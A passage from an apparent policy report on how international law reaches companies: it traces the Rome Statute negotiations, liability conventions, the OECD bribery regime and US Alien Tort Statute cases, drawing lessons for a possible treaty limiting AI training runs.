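| The court could not enforce its decision | Australia, Argentina | Relied on draft articles on penalties and enforcement that were still under negotiation |
| A company might close down, or its representative might have a conflict of interest | Sweden | No change |

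### How the proposal ended

The Committee of the Whole met again for fifteen minutes on the afternoon of 3 July. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 23rd Meeting* (1998) shows that Saland presented the working group's results on several difficult articles and asked the committee to send them to the drafters. He did not mention companies. Two weeks later the conference adopted the statute without the two paragraphs on companies, by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. France voted for it anyway, and the United States announced that it had voted against.

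According to Biggs, Saland later explained that the working group had run out of time for some of the harder issues, including legal persons. David Scheffer, who led the American delegation, agrees in *Corporate Liability under the Rome Statute* (2016) that there was too little time to consider the proposal fully, since governments had designed the court for natural persons. He adds that too few countries held companies liable under criminal rather than civil law, and that complementarity "would have been crippled as a consequence". He also believes that many governments might not have ratified a treaty that exposed companies to such a new form of liability.

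Scheffer was a participant with a position to defend, but the records support most of his account. Sweden, Lebanon, Slovenia and the United States mentioned the shortage of time on 16 June, and several delegations raised complementarity. His point about ratification has less support. Only Iran made it openly in that debate, although governments may have been franker in private.

In a passage that Biggs quotes, the legal scholar Andrew Clapham, who has written a detailed history of the negotiation, says the exclusion of companies can be seen as the consequence of a "rule of procedure" rather than something that international criminal law inevitably requires. On this reading, the delegates decided whom one court could try without deciding that companies are incapable of committing international crimes.

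### Objections of principle and of practice

If the conference had lasted another year and every country had been able to convict companies, only one of the two kinds of objection would have remained. Slovenia's objection would have disappeared, along with most of the concerns of Ukraine, Cuba and Iran. A working system of enforcement might have satisfied Australia. But Greece would still have seen no need for corporate guilt, and Lebanon and Syria would still have objected to the exemption for states. Mexico and Sweden raised both kinds of objection. Mexico wanted a court for natural persons only but also gave practical reasons, while Sweden's Bergman began with the purpose of the court and then listed problems that better drafting could have solved.

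So the negotiation is poor evidence that states rejected corporate criminal responsibility in principle. But they might not have accepted it even with more time, because a substantial group objected to the idea itself and the treaty needed broad agreement.

Scheffer reports that many more countries now have corporate criminal liability, including many parties to the Rome Statute, so the complementarity problem has become smaller. Yet he thinks an amendment to include companies would be extremely difficult. Countries whose economies depend on multinational companies would probably oppose it, because even the possibility of an investigation could be costly for them. No delegate gave that reason on 16 June 1998. If Scheffer is right, some governments would resist including companies even after the legal difficulties had gone, and the states with the largest AI companies would have the most reason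 to do so.

The amendment procedure adds to the difficulty, because two-thirds of the parties would have to approve the change and seven-eighths would have to ratify or accept it before it took effect. Scheffer considers an optional protocol, which would apply only to states that joined it, but expects that to be hard to negotiate as well. He thinks it more practical to prosecute company officers under the existing statute and to extend national criminal law to companies.

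The most useful precaution for drafters of an AI treaty would be to settle how national and international proceedings fit together before they debate whether companies can be guilty. They could provide, for example, that a serious administrative fine counts as a genuine national proceeding, so that a state without corporate criminal law could deal with its own companies without the international body taking over the case. The footnote of April 1998 had pointed towards a solution like this, but it would not have satisfied Greece or Lebanon.

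### What Article 25 kept

Article 25 of the Rome Statute, as adopted, covers individual responsibility. Its first paragraph gives the court jurisdiction over "natural persons", and the statute contains no equivalent for companies. Article 25 also preserves the separate responsibility of states under international law.

Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers anyone who commits a crime directly, jointly with others or through another person, and anyone who orders, solicits or induces one. It also covers those who aid or abet a crime for the purpose of facilitating it, for example by providing the means to commit it. People who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose are liable too, if they want to further the group's criminal activity or know that it intends to commit the crime. A manager or engineer can be liable on any of these grounds, and working for a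 company is no defence.

The paragraph on groups probably came from a dispute over conspiracy, although Biggs suggests that it preserved part of the French idea. When Saland introduced the draft on 16 June, delegates could not agree on conspiracy. According to the United Nations record, he hoped to resolve this with compromise language from the recent convention on terrorist bombings, which the final paragraph closely resembles. In any case, the paragraph makes only the contributing individual liable, and the group cannot be a defendant.

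A company can still be relevant to the case against an individual. Crimes against humanity require an attack that follows the policy of a state or an organisation. Biggs cites a judge's opinion, from the court's Kenyan investigation, that a private entity may count as such an organisation. To convict a company's director, a prosecutor might therefore have to prove that the company had such a policy.

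Scheffer describes one prosecution of a company executive, Joshua Arap Sang, who was head of operations at the Nairobi radio station Kass FM. Prosecutors accused him of using coded messages in his broadcasts to commit murder, forcible transfer and persecution around Kenya's 2007 election. In April 2016 two of the three trial judges found the evidence insufficient and vacated the charges. One of the two said that interference and political meddling had probably intimidated witnesses.

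Executives elsewhere have little reason to worry about the court. Scheffer explains that a company officer is at risk only if the conduct is part of a wider situation of atrocities that the court can already investigate. The United States, which has not joined the statute, also made agreements with more than 100 governments to prevent the surrender of its nationals to the court. Scheffer, who helped to draft the provision on which those agreements rely, says the negotiators meant it to protect soldiers, diplomats and other government personnel, not private executives. He thinks the judges could disregard the agreements when the suspect is an executive, though a government holding an American executive might not want to defy Washington by surrendering them.

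The court's list of crimes is a more basic limit. Article 22, in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, requires the conduct to have been a crime within the court's jurisdiction when it took place. It also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so they could not stretch the existing crimes to cover a prohibited training run.

### Article 28 and civilian superiors

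The delegates discussed superior responsibility on the same morning that they debated companies. This rule, which came from military law, holds a commander or manager liable for crimes by subordinates that he or she failed to prevent or punish. According to the United Nations draft of April 1998, most delegations wanted to extend it to all superiors, including civilians, but they had not agreed on how much a superior had to know.

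The United States had serious doubts about extending command responsibility to civilians but offered a compromise. Its delegate, Borek, explained that a military commander is in charge of a lethal force and can punish disobedience through military discipline, while a civilian supervisor runs a bureaucracy and sometimes cannot even dismiss a subordinate. She therefore accepted that a commander should be liable for crimes that he "should have known" about, but proposed that a civilian should be liable only for crimes that he actually knew about and that his subordinates committed at work.

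Israel wanted to add "or ought to have known" to the rule for civilians. Belgium had favoured equal responsibility for civilians and military commanders but accepted the American proposal as a useful compromise. China opposed any extension to civilians because it thought the precedents concerned armed conflict and military commanders. Australia cited Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader whom the Yugoslavia tribunal had indicted, as an example of a civilian who was effectively part of a military command.

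The working group agreed on an article about the liability of superiors, which became Article 28 of the statute. According to the United Nations record, Saland called it "a major breakthrough" when he presented it on 3 July, and warned the drafters that the text was "a delicate compromise". A military commander is liable if he or she knew of subordinates' crimes or should have known of them in the circumstances, while a civilian superior is liable if he or she knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that subordinates were committing crimes or were about to.

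This standard lies between the American and Israeli positions. A civilian cannot be convicted for carelessness alone, but a manager who refuses to read a clear warning can still be liable. The prosecutor must also prove that the superior had effective authority and control over the subordinates, that the crimes concerned activities within the superior's responsibility, and that this control had failed. Finally, the prosecutor must prove that the superior failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them to the competent authorities.

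The negotiators could settle this dispute by adjusting how much a manager had to know. They had no similar adjustment for companies, because the court could either try a company or not, although the July text was meant to narrow the cases in which it could.

An AI treaty could adopt Article 28's rule for civilian superiors without making companies criminally liable. For example, a research director might receive an internal report that a team is about to exceed the compute threshold and, after seeing its title, deliberately leave it unopened. If the treaty made the run a crime, the director could be liable for failing to stop it. A director who received no warning because the company had no system for tracking compute would probably escape liability, even if a competent company would have had such a system.

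## Treaties that reach companies through national law

In December 1997, six months before the Rome conference opened, many of the same governments signed a treaty that obliged them to hold companies liable for bribing foreign officials. The treaty created no international court, so it avoided most of the objections later raised to the French proposal. Each state would deal with companies itself, with whatever kind of penalty its legal system allowed. Older treaties on oil spills and nuclear accidents also rely on national courts, but the company's liability is set out in the treaties themselves.

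### Liability written into the treaty

In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Two years later, governments adopted the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage. Under Article III, a tanker's owner "shall be liable for any pollution damage" from oil that escapes from the ship. Claimants do not have to show that the owner was careless. The owner can avoid liability only by proving one of a few exceptions, such as an act of war or a government's failure to maintain navigation lights. In return, the owner can usually cap the total payment at a sum based on the ship's tonnage.

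Victims sue in the courts of the state where the damage occurred, and the other states in the convention must recognise the judgment. In some countries a fishing company can rely on Article III directly, but in others, including Britain, parliament first had to enact it. The convention therefore falls between the direct and indirect obligations that Vázquez distinguished, because it names the liable party and sets the rule, but a claimant needs a national court to get compensation.

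The drafters also planned for shipowners who had no money or disappeared. An owner whose ship carries more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can sue the insurer directly. Each party must ensure that any such ship using its ports is insured, wherever the ship is registered. Shipowners therefore have to comply if they want to deliver oil to a member state, even if their own state is outside the treaty. The United States never joined, for example, but an American tanker needs a certificate of insurance to unload in Rotterdam.

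The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage (1963) follows a similar plan. Each state designates or recognises the operator of a nuclear installation, and the operator's liability for an accident is "absolute". With narrow exceptions, nobody else is liable to the victims, so they cannot sue the company that built the reactor. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator must carry insurance, and if the insurance falls short, the state must pay the difference up to the limit of the operator's liability. The convention originally let states set that limit as low as 5 million dollars. A 1997 protocol raised the minimum to roughly 400 million dollars, though a state can cover part of it from public funds.

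These conventions also protect employees. The 1969 oil convention bars pollution claims against the owner's staff and agents, and the 1992 version allows such claims only if the person intended the damage or was knowingly reckless. The same protection would make engineers at AI companies less likely to face ruinous lawsuits, but it would also weaken their personal reason to refuse dangerous instructions.

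Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers both kinds of regime as models for AI. The features that might transfer are liability without fault, channelling, and shared compensation funds. Channelling could help in one of Tran's examples, in which a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model and the chatbot gives out false health information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. A treaty could settle it in advance by naming one of them as the liable party, although the other would then have less reason to be careful.

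Tran is cautious about the comparison. Private insurers can price a risk when they can identify the victims and measure the losses, but they can do neither when harm is slow and diffuse. Losses from a nuclear-scale disaster could exceed any company's resources, and governments would then have to decide whether to use public money to underwrite a private technology. Tran proposes no specific institution, because rivalry between states makes agreement on binding liability unlikely for now.

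The nuclear liability conventions bind only states that consent to them, and this has already been a problem. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Vienna Convention nor its western European counterpart when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, so farmers abroad whose produce was contaminated had no claim under either.

In a treaty on training runs, operator liability would also be limited because it applies only after damage occurs. A company that exceeded a compute threshold without hurting anyone would owe nothing. Drafters could use operator liability to compensate victims, but they would need a separate prohibition, with penalties, to stop the run.

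### Liability that each state must create

The treaty of December 1997 was the Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Until then, companies in many exporting countries could deduct foreign bribes from their taxes, according to the campaign group Transparency International. Article 2 requires each party to take the measures necessary, "in accordance with its legal principles", to make companies liable for bribing foreign officials. Under Article 3, a state whose legal system does not hold companies criminally responsible must ensure that they face "effective, proportionate and dissuasive non-criminal sanctions, including monetary sanctions". Germany could therefore join and keep its system of regulatory fines.

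UN negotiators turned this compromise into a standard clause. In December 1999, seventeen months after the Rome conference, the General Assembly adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism, based on a French draft. Article 5 obliges states to make a company liable when someone responsible for managing or controlling it commits the offence in that capacity. The liability "may be criminal, civil or administrative". The convention created no court, but it gave France much of what it had failed to obtain in Rome.

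Article 10 of the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (2000) has four parts:

1. Each state must adopt the measures necessary to establish the liability of companies, consistent with its legal principles.
2. The liability may be criminal, civil or administrative.
3. It does not affect the criminal liability of the people who committed the offence.
4. The sanctions must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and must include monetary sanctions.

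Article 26 of the UN Convention against Corruption (2003) repeats this structure, and so does Article 18 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The organised crime and corruption conventions each have about 190 parties. The cybercrime convention opened for signature in October 2025 and needs forty ratifications to take effect. States could not agree in Rome to put companies before an international court, but in these three conventions they agreed to make companies liable under national law.

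Both methods meet most of the practical objections from Rome, though in different ways.

| Objection in Rome | Oil and nuclear conventions | Bribery, organised crime, corruption and cybercrime conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Some legal systems cannot convict companies | Claims are civil, so nobody needs a conviction | Each state chooses criminal, civil or administrative liability |
| An international court could not enforce its decision | National courts give judgment and insurers pay | National authorities impose and collect the penalties |
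| A company might close down | Victims can turn to the insurer | Left to national law |
| Guilt can always be traced to individuals | Fault does not matter | Companies are liable alongside individuals |
| "Criminal organisation" is too vague | The ship register or the state identifies the liable party | The treaty defines the offence, and national law decides when a company answers for it |

The objection that companies were being singled out while states were exempt also weakened considerably, because no international body would judge either. But a state can pass a law that satisfies one of these conventions and then never enforce it. This risk would be greater for an AI treaty, because a government might regard its leading developer as a national asset.

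### Peer review and enforcement under the OECD convention

The OECD convention is the best test of whether states use such laws, because its parties examine one another and publish the results. The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* describes how a team visits the country under review and hears from officials, companies, academics and campaigners. The working group then adopts a report by "consensus minus one", so that country cannot veto it. If the country falls short, the group can issue a press release or send a mission to meet its ministers. It cannot fine a government or take over a case.

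The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of one March meeting gives examples of this pressure. The group judged Poland's reform plan insufficient and asked for another. It agreed to write to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain, and it invited Denmark's ambassador to the next meeting after Denmark had missed its reporting deadlines. It was concerned that Mexico had no foreign bribery investigations. Australia reported a new offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery. Reviews like these can get laws changed, but they have had less effect on the number of cases.

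By the end of 2024, the parties had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery through criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had imposed another 201 sanctions through civil and administrative proceedings. Criminal sanctions on companies averaged about twelve a year across all the parties, which together account for more than two-thirds of world exports. Sixteen of the 46 parties had never reported any sanction.

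Much of the increase since 2021 came from cases against companies. The OECD links this to settlements without a trial, such as deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it later if the company pays and reforms. New criminal sanctions against individuals, by contrast, fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024. A company can settle to avoid the uncertainty of a trial, while an individual facing prison has more reason to fight. Settlements help prosecutors punish more firms, but they may also let the people who arranged the bribes avoid a trial.

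Some countries have the opposite pattern. Belgium had convicted five individuals since 2013 and sanctioned no companies, according to a Belga News Agency report on an OECD review. In Italy, a company's liability for such offences is formally administrative, and the National Law Review notes that the time limit is five years for companies and 15 for individuals. In one case, the charges against the company expired while individuals still faced prosecution. Letting states choose the form of liability made it easier for them to join, but it also allowed weaker rules for companies than for people.

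Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* assessed 47 of the largest exporters, including some outside the convention, and rated only two, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers. This was the lowest level since the organisation began its assessments in 2009.

The convention has kept attracting new members despite this record, partly because a country must join it to become a member of the OECD. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*, reports that Ukraine completed the procedure in December 2026 and that its foreign minister called this a milestone towards OECD membership. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand asked to join in 2025, but China and India remain outside. An AI treaty could offer a similar reward, such as access to advanced chips, but this would mean little to a state that makes its own.

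### The American pause of 2025

The United States enforces the convention through the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which applies to American citizens and companies and to foreign companies whose shares trade on American exchanges. American prosecutors have therefore been able to punish foreign firms whose own governments did nothing. The Justice Department says its most significant cases have overwhelmingly been against foreign companies.

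On 10 February 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (Federal Register, 2025). It barred the attorney general from opening new investigations or cases for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions, and required a review of all existing ones. The stated reason was that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security". The order is very hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the OECD convention, which forbids letting national economic interest influence the investigation or prosecution of foreign bribery. At the March 2025 meeting, the other parties, who had few other options under the treaty, expressed concern, and the group invited the United States to report back in June.

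The pause ended after four months, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) set new priorities. Under the guidelines, prosecutors should give weight to cases that involve drug cartels, harm identifiable American businesses or threaten national security. They should concentrate on individuals' crimes and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures", and consider whether a foreign authority is "willing and able" to prosecute. This last test resembles complementarity, except that no international court takes the case if the foreign authority does nothing.

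American enforcement varies widely. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) reports that the two federal agencies that enforce the act brought 164 actions in Trump's first term, 96 under President Biden and eight in 2025. The number had thus fallen well before the pause, from a peak under Trump, who once called the act a "horrible law". Bribery cases take years to build, so each administration inherits much of its record from the previous one.

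Another law firm's survey, Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026), found that the Justice Department resolved only two corporate cases in 2025. The telecoms company TIGO Guatemala agreed to pay 118 million dollars over monthly cash bribes to members of Guatemala's congress. In the other case, prosecutors declined to charge the insurer Liberty Mutual, which gave up 4.7 million dollars in profits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the act against listed companies, brought no new cases.

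Enforcement was still slow in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026). In May, prosecutors asked a judge to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani, accused of taking part in a bribery scheme worth about $265 million. They called the case a foreign matter and argued that India could "better manage its internal systems". India can prosecute the bribery of its own officials, but it is not a party to the convention, so the OECD's reviewers have no mandate to check whether it does.

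Other countries continued enforcement when the United States stopped. In May 2026 Britain reached its first deferred prosecution agreement since 2021, with the defence company Ultra Electronics, which agreed to a fine of 10 million pounds. Germany introduced a bill to raise the maximum company fine for a manager's intentional offence from 10 million to 40 million euros. An OECD study, summarised by anticor.world (2026), covers 31 cases that several countries resolved together between 2008 and March 2026. Gibson Dunn sees enforcement outside the United States as still growing, while Miller & Chevalier found the signals mixed.

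These events suggest that enforcement of the convention depended heavily, though not entirely, on the United States. The convention survived the pause, and a few governments kept bringing cases, but no other party had the same combination of prosecutors, jurisdiction and willingness to pursue foreign firms. An AI treaty of this type would depend even more on the United States, which would have the most enforcement capacity and also be home to most of the companies. Drafters could reduce this dependence by giving jurisdiction to every state where a developer sells its services or keeps its computers, so that enforcement could continue if one government stopped.

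### Attempts to give companies human rights duties

Human rights campaigners wanted international law to bind companies themselves. The most ambitious attempt was the UN Norms, which a UN sub-commission approved in 2003. The first paragraph obliged companies to promote, respect and protect human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence". Later paragraphs provided for UN monitoring of companies and for reparation to victims. In 2004 the sub-commission's parent body, the Commission on Human Rights, shelved the draft, declaring that it had no legal standing and telling the sub-commission not to do any monitoring under it.

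The vague boundary was a real weakness, separate from the business lobbying that Vázquez describes. A company's influence can extend to its suppliers, its customers and the government of a country where it is a large employer. Under the Norms, it might have owed state-like duties in all those relationships. An AI developer whose model has hundreds of millions of users would have found it very hard to say where its duties ended.

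In 2005 the UN appointed John Ruggie, an American political scientist, to recommend what to do next. He rejected the Norms' legal claims and separated the state's *duty* to protect people from abuse by companies from the company's *responsibility* to respect human rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed his Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights without a vote in 2011. Principle 11 uses "should" rather than "shall" in stating that companies "should respect human rights". Companies are expected to check their operations and business relationships for harm and deal with any they find. The Principles create no new obligations in international law, and no UN body hears complaints against a company that ignores them.

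Some governments have since made parts of the Principles compulsory. A 2017 French law requires the largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious abuses, including by their suppliers. The European Union adopted a broader directive in 2024, then agreed in late 2025 to limit it to far fewer companies. As with bribery, legislation makes these companies' duties enforceable, and legislators can reduce them.

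Supporters of a binding treaty tried again in 2014, when the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to begin negotiations proposed by Ecuador and South Africa. China, India and Russia voted in favour. The opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which were home to many of the multinationals that the treaty was meant to regulate. The resolution covered only businesses with transnational operations, which made it easier for some of its supporters to accept.

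In 2017, the chair circulated a paper that still proposed obligations for companies themselves. The first full draft, in 2018, replaced them with obligations on states, and later drafts kept that approach. Under the updated draft of July 2023, states would have to regulate businesses, require them to prevent abuses, and make them liable under national law. A committee of experts would review reports from governments. Negotiators were still working through the text at their eleventh session in October 2025.

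The talks took four years to arrive at roughly the method the OECD had used in 1997, and seven years later states had still not agreed on a text. This fits Vázquez's prediction that states resist direct duties on companies, although the subject also made agreement harder, because human rights cover most of what a company can do to people, while bribery is a single, definable act. A limit on training compute would be closer to bribery in this respect. International law sometimes deals with companies more directly, as in seabed mining contracts, but there the company needs something only an international body can grant.

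### Draft Article 6(8) on crimes against humanity

The question of corporate liability, which delegates in Rome could not settle, has returned in negotiations for a convention on crimes against humanity. The convention would require states to punish these crimes in their own courts, without creating a new international court. The International Law Commission completed draft articles for it in 2019. Draft Article 6(8) requires each state, "subject to the provisions of its national law", to take measures "where appropriate" to establish the liability of companies and other legal persons. That liability may be criminal, civil or administrative.

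TRIAL International's *The Liability of Legal Persons in the Future Convention* (2026), a briefing by an organisation that campaigns against impunity for international crimes, argues that the two qualifications in the first sentence leave almost no obligation. The Commission's commentary supports much of this reading. In it, the Commission accepts that even a state that can punish companies for other crimes may find such liability "inappropriate in the specific context of crimes against humanity". A state could therefore comply with the convention without making any company liable. The Commission took its wording from a protocol on the sale of children, not from the stricter conventions on corruption and organised crime.

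TRIAL International proposes a separate article without either qualification. Sanctions would have to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A company could be held liable even if no individual's liability had been established, whereas the Rome working paper of 3 July 1998 made company liability depend on individual liability. This would help when evidence shows what a company did but not which manager decided it, as happened with IG Farben.

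The briefing overstates how strict the corruption and organised crime conventions are, because they also let states act consistently with their own legal principles. The main difference is that the conventions require real sanctions against companies, whatever form the liability takes, and the draft article does not. For an AI treaty, a clause requiring such sanctions would therefore matter more than removing every reference to national law, and some governments would insist on keeping those references.

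Several states, including Mexico, France, Thailand, Czechia and Sierra Leone, have supported a provision on companies. France and Canada have suggested moving it to a separate article. In December 2024 the General Assembly scheduled a preparatory committee to meet in January 2026 and again in 2027, and a conference to negotiate the treaty in 2028 and 2029. It gave governments until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments. The wording on companies was therefore still a draft in 2026, and the conference could change it.

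## Complicity cases against companies, 2004 to 2026

Companies rarely carry out torture or massacres themselves, so victims and prosecutors who have pursued them over atrocities have usually alleged that they helped a government or an armed group, for example by supplying equipment or money. The legal term is complicity, or aiding and abetting. A company that sells AI systems or computing power could face the same allegation if a customer misused them.

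### How much help, and what state of mind

Lawyers dispute how much help makes someone an accomplice, and whether an accomplice must have wanted the crime to happen or only known that it would.

Suppose a company rents data storage and image-recognition software to thousands of customers. One customer is the interior ministry of a country whose police torture members of a religious minority. The police use the software to pick their victims out of crowds, though it can also be used to find missing children.

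The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1998 that an accomplice's help must have a substantial effect on the crime. Under this test, prosecutors of a company that sold software to police don't have to prove that the police would have failed to commit the crime without it. In 2013 the tribunal's appeal judges also required that the help be specifically directed to the crime. They acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supplied Bosnian Serb forces, because prosecutors had not proved that he directed his aid to the forces' crimes rather than their war effort. Later that year the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected this requirement, and in 2014 a different panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal abandoned it. The specific direction requirement would have protected nearly every seller of general-purpose technology, since such products have many lawful uses.

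Courts and lawyers still disagree about whether an accomplice must act with the purpose of helping a crime or only know that they are helping. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only knowledge, as did the judge advocate in the Zyklon B case. The Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, although lawyers disagree about how strictly to read those words. In the United States, the federal appeals court in New York required purpose in 2009 and rejected a lawsuit against Talisman Energy, a Canadian oil company accused of helping Sudan's government drive people from their land, but the federal appeals court in California accepted knowledge in 2023.

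The choice between the two tests can decide a case against a supplier.

| What the software company did | If knowledge is enough | If purpose is required |
|---|---|---|
| Sold its standard service with no sign of abuse | Not complicit | Not complicit |
| Kept serving the ministry after learning that the police used the software to find people to torture | Probably complicit, if the help was substantial | Probably not complicit, if it wanted only the income |
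| Built a special tool to identify members of the minority, knowing what would happen to them | Complicit | Possibly complicit, because the special design is evidence of purpose |

A Dutch case shows how the knowledge test works for a product with ordinary uses. Frans van Anraat, a businessman, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a textile-dyeing chemical that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him personally of complicity in war crimes because he knew Iraq would turn the chemical into poison gas and use it. The judges acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved he knew of any genocidal intent. He was sentenced to 15 years, which higher courts later lengthened.

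If an AI treaty penalised people who help with a prohibited training run, its drafters would have to choose between these tests. Under a purpose test, a chip dealer could supply a customer who had announced an illegal run and escape penalty if the dealer cared only about being paid.

### The Alien Tort Statute from Sosa to Nestlé

Most lawsuits against companies for complicity in atrocities abroad relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which gives US federal courts jurisdiction over a claim by a foreign national "for a tort only, committed in violation of the law of nations". A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation. According to Hathaway's *Nestlé USA, Inc. v. Doe and Cargill, Inc. v. Doe*, courts published fewer than two dozen opinions under the statute before 1980. In 1980 an appeals court allowed a Paraguayan family to sue a former official over the torture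 and death of their son. Human rights lawyers then began to use the statute regularly, and in the 1990s they began suing companies under it.

The US Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). A Mexican doctor had sued one of the men who abducted him for American drug agents. The judges rejected his claim and held that the statute gives courts jurisdiction but does not create a right to sue. They still allowed federal courts to recognise a new right to sue in rare cases. The claimant had to show that the international rule was as definite and widely accepted as the rules lawyers knew in 1789. The federal court hearing the case then had to decide whether allowing the claim was wise, given the possible effects on foreign relations. Much of the later litigation concerned a footnote in which the judges told lower courts to consider whether international law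 extends liability to the kind of private defendant being sued, such as a company.

In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, Nigerians sued companies in the Shell group, accusing them of helping Nigeria's armed forces to attack people who protested against oil production. The appeals court in New York dismissed the case in 2010, holding that companies cannot be sued under the Alien Tort Statute. According to the National Law Review, the court reasoned that international law did not make companies liable because international criminal tribunals typically try only natural persons. In 2013 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal on the different ground that the statute does not cover wrongs committed entirely abroad. It left open whether companies can be sued under the statute.

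The U.S. Supreme Court returned to that question in *Jesner v. Arab Bank, PLC* (2018). About 6,000 foreign nationals sued Arab Bank, a large Jordanian bank, but not its officials, alleging that it had helped finance terrorist attacks in the Middle East and had cleared some of the payments through its New York branch. The Court held, by five votes to four, that foreign companies cannot be defendants under the statute. The majority noted that the litigation had strained relations with Jordan for 13 years.

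In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), men from Mali sued two American companies, Nestlé USA and Cargill. They said that traffickers had taken them as children to work as slaves on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, and that the companies had bought the cocoa and supported the farms. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by eight votes to one because the companies had made only general business decisions in the United States. In separate opinions, five of the nine justices said that American companies are not immune from such lawsuits merely because they are companies. That seemed to leave open claims against American companies for acts in the United States.

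### Two readings of the Rome conference

The argument over corporate liability in *Kiobel* and *Jesner* drew on the 1998 decision to leave companies out of the Rome Statute. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, where the Shell parent companies had their headquarters, supported Shell in *Kiobel*. In their *Brief of the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, they argued that international criminal law recognises the liability of "natural, but not legal, persons" and that international law places no direct liability on companies. They cited the Rome Statute among other authorities. On this reading, the omission of companies from the Statute showed that states had considered corporate liability and chosen not to accept it.

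Justice Anthony Kennedy took the same view in *Jesner*. He wrote that the drafters in Rome had considered and rejected jurisdiction over companies, and he treated the limits of the international tribunals as a conscious decision by states. He did not hold that international law exempts companies. According to the official summary of the judgment, he found enough doubt on the point to leave the matter to Congress. Just Security's *Jesner v. Arab Bank* adds that only three of the nine justices, including Kennedy, supported this part of the opinion.

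Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, read the same history as showing that the delegates could not agree on how one criminal court should treat companies, because some countries convicted companies of crimes and others did not. She argued that this disagreement had no bearing on whether a company can violate the bans on genocide and terrorist financing. In her view, international law sets the prohibition and each state decides how to enforce it, including whether to let victims sue companies for damages.

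Justice Kennedy looked for a settled international rule that makes companies liable, while Justice Sotomayor looked for one that exempts them. The materials from Rome contain neither, so whichever side has to prove that its rule exists will probably lose.

The conference records fit Sotomayor's account better, although she leaves out the delegates who objected to corporate guilt in principle. Both sides also had to apply the Rome delegates' debate about whom a criminal court could punish to American cases about compensation.

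The British and Dutch governments accepted that a state may create civil remedies against companies for such abuses if the facts are sufficiently connected to that state. They mainly objected to American courts hearing disputes between foreigners over events abroad.

If an AI treaty binds only states, or creates a court that tries only people, its drafters can prevent a similar argument by stating in the treaty that this choice implies nothing about companies' liability under other rules. The Rome Statute includes such a statement for states but not for companies.

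### Cisco v. Doe

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the claim that *Nestlé* had seemed to leave open. The claimants were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, and relatives of followers who had disappeared. In 2011 they sued Cisco, a Californian maker of networking equipment, and two of its executives. A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2014, and an appeals court revived most of it in 2023. No court ever tested the evidence, and in deciding whether to dismiss the lawsuit, the judges had to assume that the allegations were true.

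According to the complaint, as Sotomayor summarised it, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national system, called the "Golden Shield", to track Falun Gong followers online. Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it, so the party asked American companies for proposals. Cisco's brochures at Chinese trade shows advertised its technology as useful for the *douzheng* (a term for violent political campaigns) of Falun Gong. Internal files called the movement's members "viruses". The party chose Cisco to submit designs in 2001 and later awarded it contracts.

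Engineers in the United States then allegedly built software that recognised patterns in the internet activity of Falun Gong followers, identified individual users and passed the results to the authorities. Staff in San Jose maintained and expanded the system, and Cisco later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition. The claimants said that officials used the data to arrest them and to threaten their families during torture. If true, this goes far beyond selling ordinary routers and would belong in the last row of the table above, where even a court that required purpose might find complicity.

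The Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on 23 June 2026, holding by six votes to three that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two main reasons. First, such cases always affect foreign policy, because even a lawsuit against an American company requires a judge to examine what a foreign government did. Second, the power to create rights to sue belongs to Congress under the Constitution. In *Sosa*, the Court had predicted that courts would occasionally find a suitable case, but it had never found one itself, and Barrett wrote that the class of such cases "is a null set". She reasoned that if there is no right to sue over the violation, there can be no right to sue someone for aiding it.

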